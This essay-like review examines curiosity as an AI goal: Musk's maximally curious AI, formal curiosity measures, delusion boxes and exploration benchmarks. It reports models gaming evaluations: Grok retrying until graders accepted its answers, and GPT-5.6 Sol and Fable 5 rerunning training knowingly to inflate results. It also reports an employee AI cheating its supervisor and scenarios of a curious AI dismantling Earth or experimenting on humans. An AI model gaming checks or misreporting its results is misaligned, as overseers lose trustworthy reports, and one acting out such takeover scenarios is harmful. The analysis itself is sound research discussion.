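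For stronger minds, Armstrong suggests that a human-level AI with the chosen goal could ask an oracle, a superintelligence that only answers questions, what each of its possible actions would lead to, and then pick the best one. This works if someone can build such an oracle. Taylor is sceptical, because researchers have repeatedly found ways an apparently harmless predictor could go wrong, for instance by influencing events to make its predictions come true. Armstrong also suggests promising a superintelligence a reward for a day's work, switching it off before the reward is due, and starting again the next day with a fresh copy, though the superintelligence might well guess that the reward would never come.

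Armstrong argues that a denier has to rule out these tricks and every other one that anyone might think of. That is a lot to prove for someone who claims that a goal is impossible to build in. Most of the critics who doubt the practical form claim only that designers will probably fail, which requires much less proof. Even if they are right, the result is no safer, because when a clever employee cheats its supervisor, the machine starts pursuing the employee's goal instead of the designer's.

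A human-like employee might never reach that point. Armstrong thinks it would soon adopt the supervisor's goals as its own, as some hostages come to sympathise with their captors, and the designer could then remove the supervisor. An employee that works for puzzles has less reason to become loyal, because the world is full of puzzles, and once the employee can find them for itself, it no longer needs to make paperclips.

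## The proposal to make curiosity the goal itself

Armstrong's employee stops making paperclips once it can find its own puzzles. If an advanced AI has to be curious anyway, its designers could avoid that conflict by making curiosity its final goal, leaving it no other objective to neglect. Byrnes considers a curiosity drive bad news for alignment, but Elon Musk thinks a thoroughly curious AI would be safer than the alternatives.

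### Musk's case

Musk explained the idea in July 2023, in an online talk about his new company, xAI. Fortune (2023) reported that he wanted xAI's models to be "maximally curious" and "maximally truth-seeking". He expected an AI that was trying to understand the universe to be "pro-humanity", because "humanity is just much more interesting than not humanity". Another Fortune article (2023) quotes him comparing humanity with the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system: "probably all of them combined are not as interesting as humanity".

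Musk also explained why he would not simply give the AI good morals. "If you try to program morality, you have to ask whose morality," he said, in remarks quoted on Astral Codex Ten. He also worried about the Waluigi effect, named after the evil double of the video game character Luigi. The idea is that a machine that has learned exactly what good behaviour is may need only a small change to do the opposite. Scott Alexander replies that there is little evidence for this effect. If it were real, it would threaten Musk's plan too, since the opposite of a maximally curious AI would prefer boring moon rocks to interesting humans.

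Musk has said that AI will "most likely" be good for mankind, and that he would want to be around to see it even if it weren't (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*).

In October 2026, Musk told Tesla owners in Texas that the first value to give a superintelligence is to seek the truth as far as possible. He said the second is logical consistency, because an AI that has to obey contradictory principles will get stuck. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's account of the event, *马斯克：AI正被“枪指着头”逼着回答问题 未来可能报复人类* (2026), doesn't mention curiosity or the claim that people are interesting. Musk had been reading training records for Grok, xAI's language model. Grading programs had marked some correct answers wrong, so the model kept trying until it found an answer that would pass. He thought its reasoning read like that of someone answering at gunpoint, and he urged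 developers to treat AI well, partly because a mistreated superintelligence might retaliate. The records also show a more ordinary problem for his plan, since his developers wanted a model that seeks the truth but rewarded it for finding answers the grader would accept.

### Three formulas for curiosity

To make curiosity an agent's utility function, a designer has to decide what counts as a discovery, how to compare discoveries, and whether the agent should value having knowledge or acquiring it.

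The simplest candidate is surprise. If an agent gave an observation *e* the probability *P(e)*, its surprise on seeing *e* is:

$$S(e) = -\log_2 P(e)$$

A fair coin gives one bit of surprise per toss, and an event with a probability of 1 in 1,024 gives ten. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) proposed an agent that seeks roughly this kind of surprise. It has no teacher or ordinary rewards and tries only to explore its whole world. This works well in a world without chance, where an observation can surprise the agent only by ruling out a hypothesis it had taken seriously, so every surprise teaches it something.

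In a world with real randomness, coin tosses never stop being surprising. An unlimited agent that wanted surprise would find or build the biggest source of noise it could. A screen with a million pixels that turn black or white at random 60 times a second supplies 60 million bits of surprise per second, more than people could supply. Alexander suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity have a similar superstimulus, which would satisfy the definition perfectly but which we would find very dull.

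The second candidate is learning progress. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes an agent that stores everything it observes and keeps looking for shorter ways to describe it. Its reward is the number of bits it saves:

$$R = L_{\text{old}}(h) - L_{\text{new}}(h)$$

Here *h* is everything the agent has observed, and *L* is the length of its description of *h*, measured before and after it learns something. A string of 1,000 alternating zeros and ones takes 1,000 bits to store digit by digit. If the agent learns to write it as a 50-bit rule, its reward is the 950 bits saved. After that the string is boring, as are a dark room, which the agent can already describe briefly, and white noise, which has no shorter description. Newton's law of gravity was a great discovery by this measure, since one short formula shortened the description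 of every falling apple.

In the 2008 paper, Schmidhuber recommended this drive as an aid for the many systems whose real goal is to solve problems that others set them. He thought built-in curiosity would save computing time when rewards are rare. According to Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, he told a conference the following year that gains in compression would be the best and most moral utility function for an AI, because they would motivate it to do science and create art.

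Yudkowsky, who was in the audience, answered that the AI could do much better by building devices that encrypt a very regular stream of digits and later reveal the key. Suppose a device encrypts a trillion zeros with a random 256-bit key. The result looks like noise, so the AI needs about a trillion bits to store it. Once the device reveals the key, the AI needs only a few thousand. It has made almost a trillion bits of progress and can start again with a new key. The trick wouldn't work for an agent with unlimited computing power, which could find the key immediately by trying every one, but any superintelligence that someone could actually build would have limited computing power.

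The third candidate is the reduction of uncertainty about how the world works. The agent gives each hypothesis *ν* about the world a probability, and values an observation by how much it should expect those probabilities to change:

$$IG = \sum_{e} P(e) \sum_{\nu} P(\nu \mid e)\,\log_2 \frac{P(\nu \mid e)}{P(\nu)}$$

Suppose an agent tosses a coin that is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. The first toss has an expected surprise of 0.81 bits, but the agent can expect only 0.31 bits of information about which coin it is. Once a tail comes up, the agent knows that the coin is fair, so later tosses are worth nothing to it if it wants information, even though each would still be worth one bit if it wanted surprise.

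*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) shows that an agent with this goal doesn't mistake noise for information and avoids traps it could never leave. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that it also learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take. This is the most sensible of the three definitions and the closest to a scientist's curiosity. With unlimited power and no other goal, such an agent would carry out whatever experiments best separated its remaining hypotheses, including experiments on people.

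A purely curious agent might eventually run out of things to want. If it starts with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, it can expect to gain at most ten bits of information, after which all actions are equally good. The real world contains far more information. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) warns that the total is usually too large to collect and may be infinite, so a purely curious agent can spend all its time learning irrelevant facts. The paper repeats an old example from Howard, in which losing all your money on the stock market is as probable as having whale steak for supper, so the two events carry the same amount of information.

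Equally intelligent agents could have any of these three goals and would do very different things with the solar system. So even if every superintelligence had to value curiosity for its own sake, we could predict little about what it would do from that alone.

### The delusion box

One unusual advantage of knowledge as a goal is that an agent can't easily fake it. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a device that sits between an agent and the world. With each action, the agent can also send the device a short program that alters the agent's observations before they reach it. They called this a delusion box and asked which agents would use it. Their agents are all idealised learners like AIXI and differ mainly in what they value.

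An agent that wants reward sets the box to report the maximum reward at every step. It doesn't have to be sure that the box exists. If it could otherwise expect an average reward of 0.5 out of 1, it will start using the box by the time it thinks the box is more than two-thirds likely to exist.

An agent with a goal to reach does the same, because Ring and Orseau define its success by its observations. Each step of delay halves the value of success. If actually reaching the goal takes 20 steps and faking the observations takes five, the agent will try to fake them even if the probability that the box exists is only just over 1 in 33,000.

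An agent whose goal is to predict its observations correctly feeds itself a sequence so simple that it never makes a mistake, and it can then no longer observe the world.

The knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box. It already knows what it has told the box to show, so it learns nothing from looking, while the world outside still contains things it doesn't know. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeker may be the best design for a general AI. They call most of their reasoning "arguments" rather than proofs. This argument is about an ideal agent that already knows its environment, and they expect a learning agent to come to resemble it.

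In Muehlhauser's (2013) interview *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau suggested that knowledge might be the only non-trivial goal that an agent can't fake, though he wasn't completely sure. He also admitted that the 2011 agent could become addicted to noise and stare at a detuned television forever, which is arguably another form of self-delusion. The 2013 agent doesn't have this defect.

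An agent can also avoid the box without curiosity. The goal-seeking agent cheats because its goal is about what it observes. A machine whose goal is to make actual paperclips has no reason to use the box, which wouldn't make any. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends goals of this kind, which the agent evaluates using its model of the world. This takes an accurate model, but an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, such as shooting itself because it mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. Building such a goal into a real system is still hard, so Orseau's agent keeps some advantage.

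This advantage concerns whether the machine does what its design specifies, and has little to do with whether people would like the result. Ring and Orseau also considered a world that can rewrite the agents' code. The reward-seeking agent then behaves as if survival were its only goal, because the box already gives it all the reward it can get. The knowledge-seeker also protects itself, but it keeps investigating the world because survival alone doesn't meet its goal. People might find that harder to live with than a machine that just keeps using the box.

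### Whether it would keep us

Musk compares humanity with lifeless planets, but a superintelligence could rearrange the matter it found, so its curiosity would protect us only if it found us more interesting than anything else it could make from the same atoms. Alexander asks whether sentient lizard-people might be more interesting, at least after a thousand years of studying humans. He predicts that a maximally curious AI would scan everyone, destroy the originals, run simulations that need little compute until it understood the principles of intelligent life, and then take the Earth apart to build an enormous particle accelerator. Soares makes the same objection in a footnote to *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, where he says that keeping humans around is not the most efficient way to satisfy a curiosity drive.

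Even Schmidhuber, who expects curious AIs to be very interested in us, doesn't expect that interest to last. In the *Juergen Schmidhuber* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that they would be fascinated by life at first, lose interest once they understood it, and then learn most from others of their own kind.

Musk's best reply is that people are irreplaceable. The AI can build a particle accelerator at any time, but if it destroys humanity, it may lose the answers to questions it hasn't thought of yet. Living, thinking things are also among the hardest systems to predict, so an agent that wants to keep learning has some reason not to destroy them. This is a good argument for caution at first, but it weakens as the AI's records and simulations improve, and it would justify keeping a sample of people rather than all of them.

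Another objection is that human curiosity is selective. A child who loves dinosaurs may be bored by history homework, and most people would rather hear gossip about their friends than learn how many valence electrons carbon has, although the electrons matter far more to science. We find people fascinating largely because we are people. Alexander imagines an AI that decides the most complex thing about us is how fingerprints form, and grows a trillion fingers in vats. Musk wanted to avoid choosing whose morality to program, but making an AI curious about the right things would require a similar choice among the interests of many different humans, and the designer would still have to get the AI to adopt them.

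Musk could answer that reducing uncertainty has an exact definition that doesn't depend on anyone's taste. But an AI with that goal would have no special interest in humans, which his argument for safety requires. Training the AI on human writing might give it human interests, but it might also give it human morality, and curiosity would then lose its advantage over morality as a goal.

The hardest objection to answer is that studying people doesn't mean treating them well. Alexander points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this is usually bad for the flies. Researchers have sometimes built colonies of happy rats to see what would happen, but once they found out, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might also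 leave poverty alone to see what desperate people do.

A defender could point out that good observers try not to disturb what they study. Biologists learn things from wild animals that they can't learn from caged ones, and an AI might leave us alone for the same reason. But a biologist who doesn't want to disturb a herd also lets its sick members die. An AI that treated us this way would not bring about the age of plenty that Musk hopes for.

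Schmidhuber gives a better answer in The Hindu's *AIs won't really rule us, they will be very interested in us*, where he compares AIs to children, whom we allow to explore but punish if they burn ants with a lens. They gradually learn our values, though he admits that nobody can prove they will always behave well. This is a reasonable way to bring up a curious mind, but it works by giving the child other values that can overrule its curiosity. An AI brought up this way would no longer have curiosity as its only final goal.

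Alexander doubts that anyone could build a maximally curious AI. Suppose xAI rewards everything that looks curious, and its AI finds lost Mayan cities and sends probes to the moons of Neptune. The AI might actually want to know where every atom in the solar system is, and the easiest way to achieve that is to empty the solar system. Such an AI wants certainty, like the agent that blinds itself to avoid mistakes. Orseau's later agent wants to gain information, and would have little to learn from an empty solar system. A better formula would therefore remove this particular danger, if training could reliably instil it. Alexander grants that every developer faces the same difficulty, but thinks that near misses are unusually bad when the target is curiosity.

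Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders. Musk could then order it to be maximally curious, and tell it to stop if it started vivisecting people. An AI with curiosity as its final goal would have no reason to obey. Musk could reply that an obedient AI makes whoever gives the orders dangerously powerful, and Alexander respects his reluctance to be that person. But by choosing the AI's final goal, Musk would still be deciding for everyone, and he couldn't reverse the decision.

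## Evidence on whether capable systems need a curiosity reward

Musk would reward curiosity because he wants a curious machine. Byrnes expects developers to reward it even if they don't want to, because he thinks their systems won't become capable without it. Researchers have been testing versions of Byrnes's claim on games for more than ten years, and curiosity rewards once looked essential for some games. In 2026, language models learned to play unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people typically need, but the companies that trained them have said little about what they rewarded during training.

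### Montezuma's Revenge

The most famous test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a building full of traps. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists what a player has to do before scoring any points: climb down a ladder, jump onto a pole and then a platform, climb down another ladder, jump past an enemy, and climb a third ladder to reach a key. A system that learns only from points gets no feedback until it reaches the key. DQN, an early deep-learning system, still had a score of zero after 200 million frames. It explored by ε-greedy, usually taking the action that looked best and occasionally taking a random one.

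A curiosity reward gives the learner some feedback before it scores. At each step *t*, the system trains on the game's own reward, *e*, plus a bonus, *i*:

$$r_t = e_t + i_t$$

The simplest bonus shrinks each time the player returns to the same situation. If it is 1/√*n* on the *n*th visit, the first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. However, video game screens almost always differ slightly from earlier ones, so a plain count would treat nearly every screen as new. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) replaced the count with an estimate of how familiar a screen was, and its system explored 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge.

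Another option is to reward prediction errors. A neural network predicts what the player will see next, and the bonus is the size of its error. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) tried this on 14 Atari games, and on seven of them the player learned faster than with three other ways of exploring. But like Orseau's first knowledge-seeking agent, the player can keep earning rewards from random events, because they never become predictable.

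Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, found a way to reduce this problem. They gave a neural network random settings, never trained it, and used it to turn each screen, *x*, into a list of numbers, *f(x)*. They then trained another network, *f̂*, to produce the same numbers for the screens that the player had seen. The bonus was the squared difference between the two lists:

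$$i = \lVert \hat{f}(x) - f(x) \rVert^2$$

The trained network predicts the numbers accurately only for screens like those it was trained on, so a large error suggests that a screen is new, even though the numbers themselves are meaningless. The same screen always produces the same numbers, so the correct answer doesn't depend on chance.

Burda and colleagues compared this bonus with an ordinary prediction-error bonus and with no bonus at all, on six games where rewards are rare.

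| Game | Random network distillation | Prediction-error bonus | No bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,246 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

Random network distillation more than tripled the score on Montezuma's Revenge. Even when Burda and colleagues removed the game's own reward, the system consistently found more than half the rooms, and one run found 21. The prediction-error bonus did worse than no bonus on the same game, so how a designer defines curiosity matters a great deal. Neither bonus made much difference on Pitfall!, Gravitar or Solaris.

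Rewarding novelty also didn't teach the system to plan. To finish the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to leave easier doors shut and save two of the four keys for a pair of doors near the end. Opening a door earns points immediately, and the bonus for keeping a key was too small to outweigh those points. The system usually used its keys early and rarely finished the level.

Burda and colleagues mention that even random play finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps. They trained most of their systems for about 490 million steps, enough for random play to find the key roughly a thousand times. With that much practice, a system can start learning without a curiosity bonus, though it may take far longer than a system with one and never get as far.

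*Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) then made a fairer comparison by adding several bonuses to the same strong learning system, Rainbow. Much of the bonuses' reputation came from Montezuma's Revenge, where exploration is unusually difficult. On that game, ε-greedy did badly, while every bonus consistently reached 2,500 points. The familiarity estimate from 2016 reached 5,000, as good as the newer bonuses. But on five of six games known to be hard to explore, the bonuses did no better than ε-greedy, and on easier games they usually lowered the score. The benchmark left out some of the techniques that Burda and colleagues had found important, so it may understate what random network distillation can do.

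### Learning when to explore

All these systems trained on one game at a time, which makes it hard to learn that exploring is useful. A system that trains on many related tasks can learn this from the task reward alone. Researchers call this kind of training meta-reinforcement learning.

In a hypothetical game, one of ten levers gives 5 points per pull and the others give 1. An eleventh lever gives nothing but turns on a light above the good one. The good lever changes from game to game, and each game lasts five pulls. Pulling the eleventh lever first and then the good one earns 4 × 5 = 20 points, while trying the ten levers one by one and staying with the good one once it is found earns 11 on average. A system that plays thousands of these games, remembers earlier pulls within each game, and trains on its total score can learn to pull the eleventh lever first. If each game lasted only one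 pull, the system would learn from the same training never to pull that lever.

This works in practice. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a system trained on a similar family of games that learned the best possible strategy. It took one action that earned no reward but gave it information, and from then on only exploited what it had learned.

But the system has to discover the value of the information before training discourages it from collecting any. Early on, it doesn't know what the light means. If it guesses at random regardless of the light, it will average 7 points from five pulls, but only 5.6 if it uses one of them on the eleventh lever. So training will push it away from that lever, and it may never learn to use the light. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) found that leading methods get stuck like this when exploring means giving up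 some early reward. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (2020) likewise says that training directly on the task reward can find the best way to explore, but that the optimisation is difficult.

*First-Explore, then Exploit* avoids the problem by training one policy to explore and another to exploit. The exploring policy earns credit when what it finds helps the other policy score. This is a separate incentive to explore, so Byrnes is partly right that designers may have to add something. But surprising information earns nothing unless it helps with the task, so the incentive isn't a reward for novelty.

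### A greedy learner that explores

*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2025) suggests three conditions for a system to explore without being rewarded for exploring. The same task has to come up repeatedly, so that information stays useful. The system has to remember what happened before. And training has to credit an action for rewards that come much later.

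They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, to estimate the value of each possible action from a record of recent actions, observations and rewards. The model then always took the action with the highest estimate. In one task it chose among three levers, each with a chance of giving a reward that stayed fixed within an attempt. In the other, called Frozen Lake, it had to cross a small grid with holes in it, and reaching the goal in fewer steps earned a larger reward. After each attempt, there was a fixed chance that the levers' chances of giving a reward or the map would change.

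Rentschler and Roberts scaled the scores so that random play gets 0 and a player who already knows the answer gets 1. They varied the average number of attempts the system had at each task and how much of the record it had access to, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes.

| Average attempts per task | Memory in tokens | Score with three levers | Score on Frozen Lake |
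|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,024 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 1,024 | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| 30 | 256 | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| 30 | 128 | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| 30 | 64 | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| 30 | 32 | −0.052 | Not reported |

With 30 attempts and the longest memory, the system beat two standard methods with built-in exploration. On the levers, ε-greedy scored 0.499 and Thompson sampling (also called posterior sampling, the method Gwern described) scored 0.614. On Frozen Lake, the system tried a wide range of squares in its first few attempts and then mostly kept to routes that led to the goal. With too little memory, its score fell to the level of random play.

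Rentschler and Roberts's third condition, that the system be trained to value reward from later attempts, mattered less than they had expected. When they trained it to maximize reward from the current attempt alone, its score with the levers hardly changed, though on Frozen Lake it fell from 0.670 to 0.408. They think the model's estimates vary a little with the details of the record, so that it behaves much as if it were using Thompson sampling, but they acknowledge that they have no theory to support this.

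The experiment shows less than its title suggests. Rentschler and Roberts generated all the training data by taking random actions, so the system never had to explore during training. They also gave it a record of random play before each test. Random actions work well enough for three levers or a small grid, but they would rarely get a player through the later rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. When the system had only one pull at each set of levers, curiosity could not raise its score, so the result for that condition was bound to be close to zero.

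The experiment shows that a system can learn to investigate when that helps with its task, even if nothing in its reward is for investigating. Soares and the commenter who argued from machine learning both predicted this. The experiment doesn't show how a system that has just started learning in a large world would collect the experience it needs.

### Games without instructions

Language models are not beginners in that sense, since they have been trained on a great deal of text before anyone asks them to explore. The best-known test of how well they explore is ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 small games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. The player is told that this is a game and that the goal is to win, but not what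 the keys do or what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and each has several levels that get harder.

The games' designers wrote that a player has to decide what to aim for "based on its own intrinsic drive and environmental cues." If capable systems need curiosity, they should need it in these games. Random play rarely succeeds, because the designers rejected levels that it could beat more than once in 10,000 tries. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished.

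The score depends on how many moves the player makes, including those it uses to learn how the game works. For each level, the foundation divides the number of moves a typical successful human player makes by the number the model makes, then squares the result. A model that takes 20 moves where people take 10 gets 25% for that level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more.

At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. These scores are terrible, but they don't necessarily mean that the models learned nothing. A model that finished only the first level of a five-level game, in three times as many moves as a person, would score about 0.7% on that game.

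The models' results in March may have had causes other than a lack of curiosity. *DiG-bench* (2026), which introduces a test of whether models can discover the rules of games, also describes a side experiment with five games outside that test. These games imitated the logic of ARC-AGI-3 games in short strings of text instead of grids, and people no longer needed fewer steps than the models. The imitations weren't exact, because some of the original puzzles are about space, but the result suggests that the models had struggled partly because they had trouble seeing what was on the grid.

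Memory was another problem. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. After every move, the testing software deleted the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of moves and short notes. Once that record grew long enough, the software deleted the oldest moves too. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced old material with summaries. This raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, without retraining the model or rewarding it for novelty. The average human tester scored an estimated 48%. As with the levers and the frozen lake, exploring helped little when the player forgot what it had found.

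GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did much better. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 62.7% with the standard software, which let it carry forward only the notes it wrote, and 99.9% with an adapted version that preserved its reasoning. With the adapted version, it scored at least 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, so keeping its memory seems to have mattered more than thinking longer about each move.

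ARC Prize had expected that an AI able to finish these games would still need many more moves than a person to explore them. With the adapted software, Astra instead used fewer moves than the typical human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. In its notes, it wrote the rules of each game in a compact shorthand, along with the position of each object and plans for what to do next. This is very close to the useful kind of curious behaviour that Soares described.

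In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that the next version had become the first model to reach 100%. It did so with the adapted software, as Faisal explains in *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), and scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz reviews in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), scored 79% on that setup.

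A system can now explore small, unfamiliar worlds as efficiently as people do. This is strong evidence against the view that language models could never do so, but it doesn't show whether the models enjoy novelty, or do anything like enjoying it. Players lose points if they keep trying odd key combinations after working out how to win, so the best scores go to those who stop exploring at the right time. The games also have fixed rules and a definite end, and ARC Prize itself says they don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

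### Inventing a training method

Scientific research is much closer to the kind of exploration people usually have in mind when they say that intelligence needs curiosity. Owen and Bye's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that was meant to measure this kind of exploration. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 a strong existing method for training language models and asked each to invent a better one. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics chips and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with a method recently published by human researchers, in which an AI teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that method.

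Neither model came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of that method's improvement, but its technique made training much slower. After Owen and Bye corrected for this, the figure was 15%, and Sol seemed to have achieved this by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

When they ran out of ideas, both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that luck would make a useless method look better. Their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints." Someone curious about whether the method worked would have had no reason to do this. A reward for novelty would also have discouraged it, since the runs taught the models almost nothing.

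That is probably the best recent evidence for the critics, but it has a simpler explanation. The models were optimising for a high score, and repeating runs until one scored well by luck was easier than discovering something. A better measure of success would have removed that incentive without making the models more curious. Owen and Bye could recognise the trick because they checked the results by hand.

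The models may also have lacked skill more than interest. By the time Owen and Bye finished, newer models were available that had probably been trained on the human paper. These models didn't have to discover anything, but they still failed to match the paper's results. GPT-6 Astra did best, by rebuilding part of the published method. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but gave up after several failed experiments. A more curious model might have kept going, or a more competent one might have got the method working sooner.

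The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the models, because Owen and Bye chose a human project that had succeeded, and many human projects with similar resources presumably fail. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous problem in mathematics. Sol's success in mathematics and failure in machine learning may have more to do with feedback than with curiosity, since a mathematician can check each step of a proof, while a machine-learning experiment gives a noisy result that may mean nothing.

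### What the models may have inherited

However well a language model explores, its behavior can't settle whether curiosity is necessary, because the model learned from a record of human curiosity. Its training text describes experiments, including failed ones, and people taking machines apart to see how they work. A critic could say that language models explore well because curious people explored first and wrote about it. On this view, the curiosity drive was still necessary, but it was in the people who wrote the training data.

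This is a fair point about where the ability came from, but it gives less support to the claim that a highly intelligent system must value discovery for its own sake. A model could succeed on ARC-AGI-3 by copying the way scientists investigate things, whether or not it also copied their love of the subject. If it copied only the behaviour, a designer can have that behaviour without the drive. If it copied both, the designer may have a curious machine without having asked for one.

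Rentschler and Roberts's system has the same problem, because it began as a language model. They also cite work from 2017 that avoids the problem, because its networks weren't trained on text. These were recurrent networks, a kind of neural network with a built-in memory, and they learned to explore from task reward alone. But their tasks were far simpler than anything a frontier model does.

It is also hard to know what the companies rewarded. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits years of research on "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" without describing the rewards. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was impressed by the model's results, but complained in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) about how little outsiders know about how it works. Astra's success may be evidence for Byrnes's prediction if OpenAI used a bonus for trying unusual approaches, but it counts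 against the prediction if OpenAI didn't. Language models also normally choose each word partly at random, so they try different answers during training even if nobody rewards variety. This built-in randomness is a very simple way of exploring, but it isn't a curiosity reward.

A company could also have trained its models on large numbers of games like those in ARC-AGI-3. The foundation warns about this in its paper, and suspects that something similar happened with its earlier puzzles. During one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct code numbers for the puzzles' colours, although the instructions hadn't mentioned them. Practice on similar games would make the scores weaker evidence of general intelligence. But it would fit the view that systems learn to explore from task reward, because practising many related games for points is how meta-reinforcement learning works.

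Open systems should be easier to study because researchers can know exactly what they are changing. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%, and Faisal reports that all the winning entries are open source. Earlier that year, the same team won an interim prize with a small language model that, according to ARC Prize, treated each game as a programming problem and wrote Python code to solve it. Researchers could add a curiosity reward to a system like that, or remove one, and measure the effect, though the result might not apply to a much larger model.

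### A test that could separate the explanations

To distinguish the effects of human writing, task reward and a curiosity reward, researchers would have to vary them separately. They could train four groups of systems on a large and varied set of games. Two groups would start as language models and two with random weights. Within each pair, one group would train only on the score and the other would also get a bonus for novelty. All four would have the same memory and total computing power, including any used to calculate the bonus. The final test would use new kinds of games, including some that require players to give up points early to get information.

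If the systems that began with random settings explored well without a bonus, task reward would be enough, at least for games of that difficulty. If they failed without a bonus but the language models didn't need one, human writing would probably be the substitute for curiosity. If both groups without a bonus stopped improving well below the others, that would be good evidence that Byrnes is right. The researchers would have to train the systems long enough to distinguish one that can't learn to explore from one that only learns more slowly, since even random play eventually finds the key in Montezuma's Revenge.

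None of this would show whether a system that explored well had a curiosity drive. To test that, the researchers could add a door to each game that took away 5 points when opened. Behind it would be a picture that was new to the system but didn't help it win. A system that investigates only because information tends to be useful might open the first few doors, but it should stop once it has learned that they don't help. A system that kept opening them after a hundred useless pictures would be pursuing something other than points.

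## Whether curiosity can be kept in the service of a specified objective

A system that keeps giving up points to look at useless pictures is no longer doing what its designer wants. According to the third step of the argument against orthogonality, designers can't prevent this, because curiosity works only as an end in itself and so won't stay subordinate to an arbitrary objective. Engineers have dealt with a simple version of the problem since the early 1990s, when Schmidhuber first rewarded programs for observations they failed to predict.

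### The noisy TV

A system rewarded for failing to predict what it will see next can collect that reward indefinitely by watching random static on a television. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested how serious it was in a virtual maze of nine rooms, where the system received a task reward only for reaching the last room. Without a curiosity reward, it never reached that room in any trial. With a bonus for prediction errors, it usually learned to get there every time. Adding a television that the system could switch to a random channel slowed learning drastically, though in some runs the system still learned to reach the goal consistently.

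Curiosity can also seem to serve an objective only because someone designed the environment so that it would. In the same study, systems trained on curiosity alone, without learning from their scores, beat random play on about three-quarters of the Atari games. In Breakout, losing brings back a wall of bricks that the system has already seen many times, so it learned to keep the ball in play. Burda and colleagues think curiosity worked largely because game designers put new things where they want players to go. Two curiosity-trained programs playing Pong against each other were not rewarded for winning, and they learned to keep the ball in play for so long that the game software broke down.

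One early fix counted only prediction errors about things the system could affect, so that it would ignore static it couldn't control. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes how researchers defeated this fix by giving the system a remote control, which let it cause the unpredictable changes itself.

Another approach is to reward only the part of the error that learning can remove. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) train a second network to predict the error that will remain once the main network has learned all it can. The bonus is the current error minus this prediction.

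Bhaskara and Wang tested the idea on a grid of 900 squares. Each square in one half always shows the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each square in the other half shows a new random pattern on every visit. On their scale, the best possible prediction of a random pattern has an error of about 7.07. A system with an error of 7.1 on a random square therefore receives almost no bonus, while the same error on a learnable square earns nearly the full 7.1. After 35,000 steps, they measured how well each system could predict the learnable half.

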